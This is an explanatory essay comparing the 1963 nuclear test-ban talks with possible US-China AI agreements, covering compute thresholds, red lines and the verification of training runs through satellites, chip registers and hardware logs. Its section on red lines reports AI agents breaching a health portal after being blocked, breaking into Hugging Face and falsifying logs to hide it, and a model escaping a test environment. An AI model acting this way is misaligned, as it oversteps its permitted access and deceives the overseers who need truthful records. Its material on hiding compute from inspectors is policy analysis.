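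The argument over inspections moved to a disarmament committee of eighteen nations. The figures below are for inspections on Soviet territory each year. They come from the records that Burr and Montford summarise and from two letters to Khrushchev, one from Kennedy (*Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, 1963) and one from Kennedy and Macmillan (State Department, *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, 1963).

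| Date | Western request | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | none |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |

The Soviet offer of December 1962 rested partly on a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would accept between two and four on-site inspections a year. Kennedy replied that Dean had only ever mentioned eight to ten. The interpreter supported Dean, but there is no American record of the conversation. Khrushchev therefore thought he had already met the American figure, while Kennedy thought he himself had made a large concession and was owed one in return. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection.

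Better seismology had meanwhile weakened the case for a large number of inspections. In May 1960, American officials planned to inspect a fifth of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75, which they expected to mean about 20 inspections a year. By 1962, Richards and Zavales report, improved earthquake records had reduced the expected number of such events in the Soviet Union to 10 to 15. A fifth of that is two or three, which is what Khrushchev was offering. This calculation favors the Soviet position too much, because the West's latest draft had no threshold and smaller events would also have counted. Even so, the West's request for seven inspections did not follow from the rule that had produced 20.

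In January 1963 Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to go lower and settle for five inspections a year, but the Soviets would not discuss any number above three, and Khrushchev regarded the inspectors as spies. By April the gap between the two sides' offers was four inspections a year, which Kennedy and Macmillan wrote "should not be impossible to resolve". They added that the two sides also disagreed about how inspectors would work. Khrushchev wanted to fix the number first and the procedures afterwards, and the West wanted the reverse. Even with an agreed number, Richards and Zavales doubt that the US Senate would have approved a full ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, held that the country had to keep testing in every environment to stay ahead.

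At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes, that would record inside a country without foreign staff. Khrushchev took up the idea in the test-ban talks and offered three sites. Kennedy pointed out that the American scientists had spoken only for themselves and that none was a seismologist. He also objected that all three sites lay outside the main earthquake zones, where the stations would be least useful for telling earthquakes from explosions. Khrushchev agreed to move two of them. The Americans thought they might manage with seven stations, but the Soviets would accept only three.

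### What the treaty bans

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not also ask for a moratorium on underground tests. The Moscow talks began on 15 July. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, and his British colleague, Lord Hailsham, raised a full ban, Khrushchev withdrew every concession he had made on inspections. The American delegation had brought one seismologist, Frank Press. It asked for meetings with his Soviet counterparts but learned that they were all out of town or otherwise unavailable.

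The negotiators then worked from the limited draft that the West had presented in August 1962. The treaty they initialled on 25 July forbids nuclear explosions in the three environments. It also forbids an explosion anywhere else if its radioactive debris spreads beyond the borders of the country responsible. The Western drafters included this clause to stop a government from piling a little earth over a bomb on the surface and calling the test underground. The treaty has no time limit and is open to all countries. A party may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

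The treaty provides for no control posts, inspections or commission, and each side relied on its own monitoring. This worked well in the atmosphere, where American sound detectors had picked up the first Soviet test of September 1961 almost at once. The two governments also banned tests in outer space and inland waters, although in 1962 a panel under Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, had judged that the planned system could detect tests in the atmosphere and the sea but would have difficulty detecting these.

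The debris clause soon caused trouble, because underground tests sometimes leak. The National Security Archive (2013) published records of the disputes. When debris from a Soviet test reached the Far East in January 1965, the United States protested and the Soviet Union denied that anything had crossed its border. The Americans interpreted the clause as covering both radioactive gases and particles, while the Soviets thought it covered only particles. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry sent a cloud 8,000 feet (2,400 metres) into the air, and particles reached Canada. No commission existed to rule on such cases, so the two governments complained to each other in private.

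### Did the expert talks cause the treaty?

The expert talks helped start the negotiations. The experts' report met Eisenhower's condition for opening them and gave supporters of a moratorium in Washington something to cite. It also gave the diplomats a shared vocabulary of control posts, yields and unidentified events, which they were still using in 1963. The experts agreed about the air and the sea, which the treaty covers, but left the question of underground inspections open.

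American stations and aircraft were already detecting Soviet tests in the air before the experts' conference met. A ban on atmospheric tests was on offer from April 1959, after the experts had settled how to detect them, but a treaty took another four years and a change in Khrushchev's position. The detection network the experts spent most of the summer designing was never built. More data worsened the scientists' disagreement about underground tests, and the governments came closest to a broader treaty in early 1960, just after the scientists had failed to agree.

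Barth attributes the treaty's limits directly to the scientists' quarrel. He writes that the two countries could not agree in 1959 on how to detect small underground explosions and "therefore settled for" a limited ban. The quarrel helps explain why the treaty left out underground tests, but there were other causes. The American military wanted to go on testing, and Khrushchev would not allow more than three inspections a year. The quarrel also does not explain why there was a treaty at all. Barth credits the Cuban Missile Crisis with moving both sides to make a serious effort.

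In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), Jacobson and Stein describe a search for technical agreement that ended in deadlock, followed by a search for political compromise during which the differences narrowed. They began studying how science affected the negotiations in 1961 and widened the subject when the treaty was signed. They interviewed Eisenhower, his science advisers, Bethe, Teller and Fisk, but do not say which statements come from the interviews, so readers cannot check them.

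One explanation is that much of the difficulty in negotiating a test ban came from American policy. The United States wanted both to develop nuclear weapons and to control them, and it tended to imagine control as a large international organisation, without asking closely what the task required. The long disputes over the control commission and its staff fit this explanation. The 1963 treaty avoided the conflict because it created no organisation and let weapons development continue underground. The experts' meeting helped bring the governments into negotiations, but the treaty depended on both governments deciding that they could accept underground tests.

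### Underground testing after 1963

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on conditions, the first of which was an extensive programme of underground tests. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 in September. Over the next three decades the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Britain, China and India carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' weapons development. It did greatly reduce fallout, although France, which refused to sign, tested in the atmosphere until 1974, and China did so until 1980. A US-Soviet treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

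The dispute led the Defense Department to raise government funding for seismology more than thirtyfold, and a new worldwide network of about 125 standard stations began recording earthquakes and explosions. Seismologists found that underground explosions produce much weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes of similar strength, which gave them a far better way to tell the two apart than first motion. By the late 1960s, according to Richards and Zavales, they could monitor a ban as well as Washington had wanted in 1963. President Jimmy Carter tried to negotiate a full ban in the late 1970s but failed because of the Pentagon's doubts and Cold War tensions.

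## What act could an AI agreement prohibit?

An AI agreement could prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute. Of the candidate prohibitions, this is the one whose violation two governments could most easily agree on, because they would only have to count the compute used. The other candidates are a dangerous capability, AI that automates AI research, a forbidden use, and superintelligence, and each calls for a judgement that an accused government could dispute. But developers get more out of the same compute every year, so a compute limit that made sense when governments signed it could be nearly useless a few years later.

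The test-ban negotiators knew what an underground explosion was and argued about whether they could identify one with their instruments. Under an AI agreement, two governments could have every record of an event and still disagree about whether it was a breach.

### A training run above a compute threshold

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would have the United States and China lead a coalition that restricts AI training based on the total compute used.

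| Compute used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would have prohibited it. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. The draft lets people keep that many chips unsupervised and requires larger clusters to be in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor them.

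Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A developer could make a run look smaller by changing how many digits its chips use in arithmetic. The draft therefore counts operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, and uses the higher count.

The limit on further training applies to each run, and the wording does not settle whether several runs on the same model add up. If they don't, a developer could do ten runs just under 10^22 FLOP, almost 10^23 in total, without needing approval. Negotiators could close this gap by counting all the training a model has ever had, but developers would then have to keep a training record for every model.

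Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting compute instead, and they call the specific limits guesses that need further study.

### How a threshold erodes

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose a capability takes 10^25 FLOP to train today, and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* every year. After *t* years it takes 10^25 / r^t FLOP. Scher and colleagues use *r* = 3, based on estimates by Anson Ho and colleagues of past progress in language models. The table compares this with a faster rate, *r* = 6.

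| Years from now | FLOP needed, falling 3 times a year | FLOP needed, falling 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

A ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP would stop covering this capability after about two years and one month at the slower rate, and after 15 months at the faster one. Unsupervised chips would also become more useful. Sixteen H100s would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 FLOP. After two years of progress, they could produce an equally capable model in a little over two years at the slower rate, or in under seven months at the faster one.

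Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may keep unsupervised. If that number fell by a factor of three each year, 16 chips would become about five after one year and fewer than two after two. Scher and colleagues point out that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

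The decline is also uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. A treaty body that lowered its limits on a schedule would not anticipate such a jump. However, the past rate might not continue under a treaty, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments, which the treaty would also restrict.

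Later training weakens the threshold further. Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then train it again on narrower material or on problems with checkable answers. This second stage can add valuable skills with a fraction of the original compute. A developer can also start from someone else's finished model, and many of the models above 10^24 FLOP are free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using those models, so their lower limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant only to prevent large modifications. A small model can also be trained on the answers of a larger one, in which case its compute total omits the compute used to train the larger model.

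Developers can also use more compute when they run a model. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, they have had models work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. They can also run a model many times on the same problem and pick the best attempt. Neither method changes the parameters, so neither counts as training. Two companies could therefore get very different results from the same legal model, depending on how many chips each ran. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because limits on use would need much more intrusive controls. They concede that those controls would become necessary once anyone had trained a model that could do catastrophic harm in use, which is one of their reasons for wanting an early halt.

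### A named dangerous capability

A treaty could skip the substitute and name the abilities that governments fear. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing proposed a set of red lines of this kind. In their view, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
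- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

Chinese officials use similar terms. The AI safety framework that China's internet regulator published in 2024 and expanded in 2025 lists the risks of a system that acquires outside resources, replicates itself and seeks power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The two governments could probably write a common list without much trouble.

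They would have more trouble applying it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting medical data entered an Australian government health portal after security controls blocked it. It obtained internal documents and tried to write to the server, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). In July, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In August, the Chinese company Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

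All three events look like things the Beijing scientists wanted to prevent, but it is hard to say which of them crossed a red line. A government defending its own company could say that the Australian breach caused no serious financial loss, or that Kimi K3 merely failed a test meant to find such failures. Each case would depend on how words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" are interpreted, and both governments have companies to protect.

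A capability is also harder to establish than an event. Testers can show that a model is able to design a pathogen by getting it to do so, but a failed attempt does not show that it cannot, because they may have prompted it badly or given it too little time or the wrong tools. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. By the time a model is tested, it already exists and its owner can copy it. The 1963 treaty avoided this difficulty by banning explosions while letting signatories own bombs of any power.

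### AI that automates AI research

Some researchers most fear AI that takes over the work of improving AI. Each generation could then build the next, and progress that now takes years might take months. Any compute threshold would also lose its effectiveness faster. Scher and colleagues want to stop AI development before it reaches that point.

Two governments would find it hard to say when AI research had become automated, because automation arrives one task at a time. A programmer asks a model to fix an error, later has it write and run a whole experiment, and later still lets it choose which experiments to run. Many companies that don't build AI models use the same tools in the same way. Developers are also open about the goal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief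 AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea".

The draft treaty would restrict the research itself, whoever or whatever does it, so that no one has to identify the moment. The restrictions would cover methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials, would remain legal. An international office would decide which restricted research to ban and which to monitor.

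Scher and colleagues call the restriction unfortunate but necessary, because a limit on compute alone would let capabilities keep rising through better methods. The precedents they cite include the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret unless officials released it, and the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, where biologists agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

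Rival governments did not have to agree that a breach had occurred in either case. American officials applied the 1946 law to information within their own jurisdiction, and the biologists were restricting their own work. An AI agreement would have to separate restricted research from ordinary work that may produce the same results. A team that finds a cheaper way to train a model on medical scans, for example, may have found a cheaper way to train every model. Governments would differ on whether that counted as restricted research, depending on whose team it was.

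### A forbidden use

The United States and China have already agreed on one limit on the use of AI. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". jacquesthibs notes that China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

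A rule like this is relatively easy to accept, because it doesn't stop any company from selling anything and governments command their own armed forces. It also appeals to Chinese experts who want talks to stay narrow. AI Safety in China summarised a list by one of these experts, which included red lines in nuclear command alongside cyberattacks and crisis communication. The expert also warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on civilian AI.

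The phrase "human control" is less clear than it sounds. In September 2026 CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report identified its cargo as nuclear material. Just before the operation, an officer took a second look and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Had the officer not checked, a human would still have ordered the boarding because of an AI error. A rule that humans must decide would have allowed this.

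Governments could try to ban a type of system instead. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, even where blinding is only one of their combat functions. That approach works for a device designed for a specific purpose, but the same language model may both summarise intelligence reports and draft letters. Even a perfectly observed ban on certain uses would not slow the training of more powerful models, which is what most people who cite the test ban for AI worry about.

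### Superintelligence itself

Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Two governments could not confirm that a system met this definition without letting it attempt this. The draft treaty therefore presumes that anyone who trains a model above the limits without authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. The parties also promise to avoid any activity that "materially advance[s]" towards it, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. So although the treaty's stated object is superintelligence, in practice a government would be accused of an oversized training run or banned research.

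The word has also acquired a second meaning. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that requires the US government to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" and to stop recognising the older term. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* uses the new name for recommendation algorithms and image generators. In that usage, a ban on super intelligence would ban all AI, so American negotiators would need a new word for what Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

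Agreement on the idea is also uneven. The Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and some Chinese readers take the phrase to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* describes views ranging from an ordinary technology adopted over decades to superintelligence within a few years. A sceptical government could renounce superintelligence in principle without giving anything up, but accepting a limit of 10^24 FLOP would mean giving up a great deal to prevent something it does not expect to happen. Without that limit, the renunciation contains nothing that anyone could check.

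### Liu Chong's risk levels

Liu Chong argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to set a clear boundary between safe and dangerous, according to 최's *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, which cites the South China Morning Post. He proposes that governments replace abstract red lines with a system that adjusts the level of response as the risk changes. Liu made this argument in September 2026, just after the presidents' summit in Washington. He directs a centre for science, technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank with links to the Ministry of State Security.

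Under Liu's proposal, the two countries would begin by agreeing on definitions, such as how much autonomy is dangerous, which model behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training. He does not ask them to adopt the same industrial policy or share their models' parameters. He does want American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since most leading American models are closed to outsiders. Both requests suit China, whose companies publish many of their models, but that does not make his argument wrong.

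The erosion arithmetic supports Liu's premise, but his remedy would still require thresholds. The point at which a developer should stop training is a threshold, and a scale with several levels has several. Someone would also have to decide when the world had moved from one level to the next. Other scholars at Liu's institute still support fixed limits. In *中美AI博弈｜從斷鏈走向智能向善 為何需建立安全紅線？*, Li Yan, who heads the institute's work on technology and cybersecurity, called for a multilateral framework that would cap the intensity of competition or draw red lines.

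Scher and colleagues also expect their limits to change, and propose a procedure for changing them. The head of the treaty's technical body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from a council on which the United States and China each have a veto. At Geneva in 1958, the Western delegates feared that a veto would let a cheating country block an inspection. Under this procedure, a veto would restore the old limit, which allows more capable models every year, so a government could gradually make the treaty ineffective by refusing every change.

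### Does a general-purpose technology leave anything to ban?

Sceptics object that AI, unlike sarin, has too many civilian uses for a treaty to define clearly what it prohibits. Scher and colleagues ran into this difficulty in their draft treaty. They admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want a more precise one that excludes things like spellcheckers. But they worry that if the definition is too narrow, researchers could switch to a method it doesn't cover. They also found no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they used total computing power to avoid drawing one.

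The objection is strong against bans on capabilities or uses, where someone has to separate the harmful from the harmless. It is weaker against a compute threshold, which prohibits something definite regardless of purpose. But a compute threshold prohibits too much. It would ban a very large medical model just as it would a cyberweapon, unless the treaty's technical body granted an exception, which the draft allows for medical technology and self-driving cars. Exceptions bring back the question of purpose, and each government would have reasons to see its own projects as medical.

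### Nuclear lines were negotiated too

Supporters of an AI treaty can reply that diplomats also had to argue over what counted as a nuclear test. Both superpowers once hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and reservoirs or free natural gas, and the Western draft of 1962 exempted such peaceful explosions. In Moscow the following year, Harriman gave up the exemption in return for Soviet acceptance of the withdrawal clause. The treaty therefore covers any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments, so nobody has to judge an explosion's purpose. The Soviet test of January 1965 whose debris reached the Far East was an excavation experiment that created a reservoir in Kazakhstan.

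The 150-kiloton limit that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in 1974 needed more bargaining. It applied to weapon tests, and a separate 1976 treaty set the same limit for single peaceful explosions. Designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not be violations. In the 1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviets had probably exceeded the limit. Part of the disagreement arose because a yield formula based on Nevada's geology overestimates the size of tests in Kazakhstan. Both treaties entered into force in 1990, after the two sides had negotiated new rules for measuring yields.

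Even for a complete ban on nuclear tests, countries had to negotiate what to prohibit. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, American weapons scientists carried out experiments that released less nuclear energy than a pound of TNT, and the United States did not count them as tests. In the talks on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, the nuclear powers at first wanted to permit yields ranging from a few pounds of TNT to hundreds of tons, but they eventually agreed to permit none. The 1996 treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. The United States interprets it as forbidding any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, and has accused Russia of not keeping to that standard.

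This history shows that a treaty need not wait for a definition that settles every borderline case. Governments lived for decades with rules whose boundaries they disputed, because nearly all the explosions that mattered were far from borderline. The same could be true of a compute limit, since a run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times a limit of 10^24 FLOP however one counts. Peaceful nuclear explosions are an even closer precedent, as the negotiators banned them in the three environments along with military ones to avoid having to tell the two apart. However, the negotiators were giving up an experimental engineering method, whereas a limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop some of the world's largest companies from developing their main product.

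The reply does not address erosion. A limit of 150 kilotons allowed the same explosion in 1990 as in 1974. A limit of 10^24 FLOP likewise allows the same amount of arithmetic each year, but at the past rate of progress, a run at the limit would after two years produce what had first taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP. Nuclear designers also learned to do more with each test, and the 1963 treaty hardly slowed them. But the treaty still reduced fallout, because the explosions it banned were the source of it. A training run does little harm while it is running, so a ban on large runs is useful only if it prevents dangerous models from being built. It stops doing that once developers can build them under the limit.

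## Could a breach of an AI agreement be detected?

Governments could probably find the site of a very large training run today if its owner made no serious effort to hide it. A run a tenth of that size would look like ordinary computing from outside. Engineers have designs and a few pilot projects for checking what the chips in known data centres compute, but no government could yet rely on them to check a rival.

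The United States could detect Soviet nuclear tests from outside Soviet territory, but a computation produces almost no signal that crosses a border. A data centre uses electricity and gives off heat whether it is training a forbidden model or processing bank payments. Foreign governments can study the products an AI company releases, but they learn nothing that way about models it keeps to itself. Most checking therefore requires access to chips or buildings, which the other government has to grant.

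### What inspectors would need to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such checking could work. The RAND working paper, released before formal peer review, draws on a review of the research and interviews with 18 specialists. It covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of advanced chips used for several months, and assumes a state that is determined to hide a breach.

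In their scheme, each operator first declares which chips it owns and what it used them for. Inspectors then have to establish four things:

- The operator really did the work it declared.
- That work complied with the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- There are no undeclared clusters of chips.

A government that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check. Suppose inspectors had a 90% chance of exposing a breach inside a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a secret cluster. The government would sensibly build the secret cluster, so the chance of detecting the breach would be about 20%.

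Baker and colleagues think states could eventually build six largely independent layers of checking. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because a determined state could get round them. The table covers the main methods and their status in late 2026.

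| Method | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Where large data centres are | Exists; unreliable below about 10 MW |
| Chip production and sales records | Who bought most AI chips | Exists, with large gaps |
| Inspection of declared data centres | Whether chips and buildings match the declaration | Exists for nuclear sites, proposed for AI |
| Logs made by the chips | What each chip computed | Demonstrated in limited form, probably hackable |
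| Logs and sensors beside the chips | Whether a data centre did undeclared work | Laboratory measurements and early pilots |
| Re-running samples of declared work | Whether the operator did what it declared | Pilot under construction |
| Whistleblowers | Any kind of breach | Exists; effectiveness unknown |

### How large is a forbidden run?

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP and a government decides to carry one out in 100 days. The run needs about 1.16 × 10^19 operations a second. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do roughly 10^15 a second at best, but chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 35% of that speed, the government needs about 33,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site needs about 46 MW. A smaller run over the same 100 days would need proportionally fewer chips and less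 power.

| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 33,000 | 46 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,300 | 4.6 MW |
| 10^24 FLOP | 330 | 0.46 MW |

The inputs are round numbers, and other reasonable choices would change the results somewhat. At 1 kW per chip, for example, the largest run would need 33 MW. The last row is the limit that Scher and colleagues propose in their draft treaty. A run of that size uses hundreds of chips, so it falls below what Baker and colleagues set out to verify.

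### Satellite images and electricity

Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that these images can reveal data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-class chips, by their cooling equipment. Above 5 to 10 MW, operators find it economic to install cooling towers, but a 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one beside a small building stands out.

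A 1 MW data centre would use air-cooled machines of the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets. At 0.1 MW the whole cluster fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive outside. Joshua Clymer tested software that classifies buildings by such outward features, and it recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

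On these figures, analysts would see the 46 MW site and miss the 4.6 MW one. Electricity records could narrow the search, since a data centre, unlike most businesses, draws power steadily day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and American officials have counted 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. The inspecting government would also need the other country's electricity companies to hand over the records.

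All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The largest run's 33,000 chips fall within the range. They stress that deliberate concealment has been studied very little, so the range reflects ignorance more than measurement.

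A photograph of a data centre also cannot show what its chips are doing. Finding the site of a nuclear test was nearly the same as finding the breach, but a data centre may be entirely legal, so locating one does not establish a breach.

### Counting chips

Newly made chips are easier to track than buildings because so few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the most advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies produce that memory, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. An inspectorate could record each AI chip at the factory and track it through testing and packaging to its data centre. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of known plants.

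Inspectors could check the register without finding every chip. Baker and colleagues propose verifying random samples from manufacture to destruction. If a share *p* of the listed chips are missing from their registered locations and inspectors ask to see *k* chips chosen at random, the probability of finding at least one missing is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 33,000 of them, enough for the 10^26 run, checking 100 chips gives a 97% chance of exposing a gap. If it has moved 3,300, inspectors need about 1,000 checks for nearly the same chance, and if it has moved 330, about 10,000. Smaller breaches are therefore harder to detect by counting, but the difficulty grows much more gradually than with satellite search, because inspectors can compensate by checking more chips. Real inspectors would do somewhat worse, since some missing chips would have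 innocent explanations, such as a failed unit that somebody threw away without reporting it.

The sampling covers only chips on the register, and nobody has a complete register. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, about 1.1 million have unnamed Chinese owners, and 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is 30 times as many as the largest run in the example needs.

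Knowing who bought a chip also doesn't establish who uses it. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents computing power to Chinese firms from data centres in South-East Asia. American investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China in breach of export controls. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and sent agents to check Megaspeed's sites with the Singaporean police. In November 2026 the Justice Department was still pursuing the criminal case. That month Washington ordered overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries to identify the end users, which suggests officials could not learn this from sales records.

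The United States is enforcing its own law here, on its own companies' products and with a friendly government's help. Under a treaty, it would also need to trust Chinese records of chips made in China, and China would need to trust American ones. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze that problem.

### Inside a declared data centre

Inspectors who enter a declared data centre can count the chips and compare their serial numbers with the register. They can check the building against its plans for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants, and install cameras that reveal any tampering. Nuclear inspectors have done such work for decades, so doing it for an AI agreement would mostly require staff and permission. But inspectors cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a forbidden model, so they also need records of the computation.

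#### Logs made by the chips

Many AI chips already have the security features that such a record would use. One of them, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved software. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, that software would record the code, data and results of each job, then sign the record with a digital key that the chip's owner cannot read. An inspector could check the signature later. Manufacturers could also build chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, so a hidden cluster would soon become useless.

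This would give inspectors the most direct view of any method, and parts of it already exist. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all introduced or announced chips with a feature called Confidential Computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic. Developers have also published a limited version of the signed certificates.

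These features protect customers against ordinary hackers. A treaty would need them to withstand a government that owns the chip, can examine it in a laboratory and may control the company that designed it. Their record against much weaker attackers is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module, and in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant Intel and AMD technology. Engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

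#### Logs made beside the chips

Separate devices avoid much of this difficulty, because their makers can design them for security alone and fit them to existing data centres. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose one for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The process has four steps:

1. The device copies everything that passes in or out.
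2. It computes a hash of each piece, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the data.
3. The inspecting side receives only the fingerprints, and the operator keeps the original data.
4. Later, the inspecting side picks fingerprints at random. The operator has to deliver the matching data to a secure facility, where a computer checks it and repeats the calculation.

The operator cannot rewrite its records afterwards, because the fingerprints would no longer match. Both sides can watch the signals through glass splitters that contain no electronics, so neither needs to trust the other's processors.

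The sampling formula applies here too. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records. If the operator falsified only 0.01%, the chance is 27%. The design aims to stop the results of a secret computation from leaving the data centre through the cables, but it does not prevent the computation itself. It assumes that guards or cameras prevent anyone from carrying the results out, and it does not cover undeclared sites. The inventors had not built the device when they published, and expected a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months.

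Taps on the connections between the chips themselves would reveal more about the computation. But on the most advanced systems those connections are often part of the chip package, so manufacturers would have to redesign them to add taps.

#### Power meters

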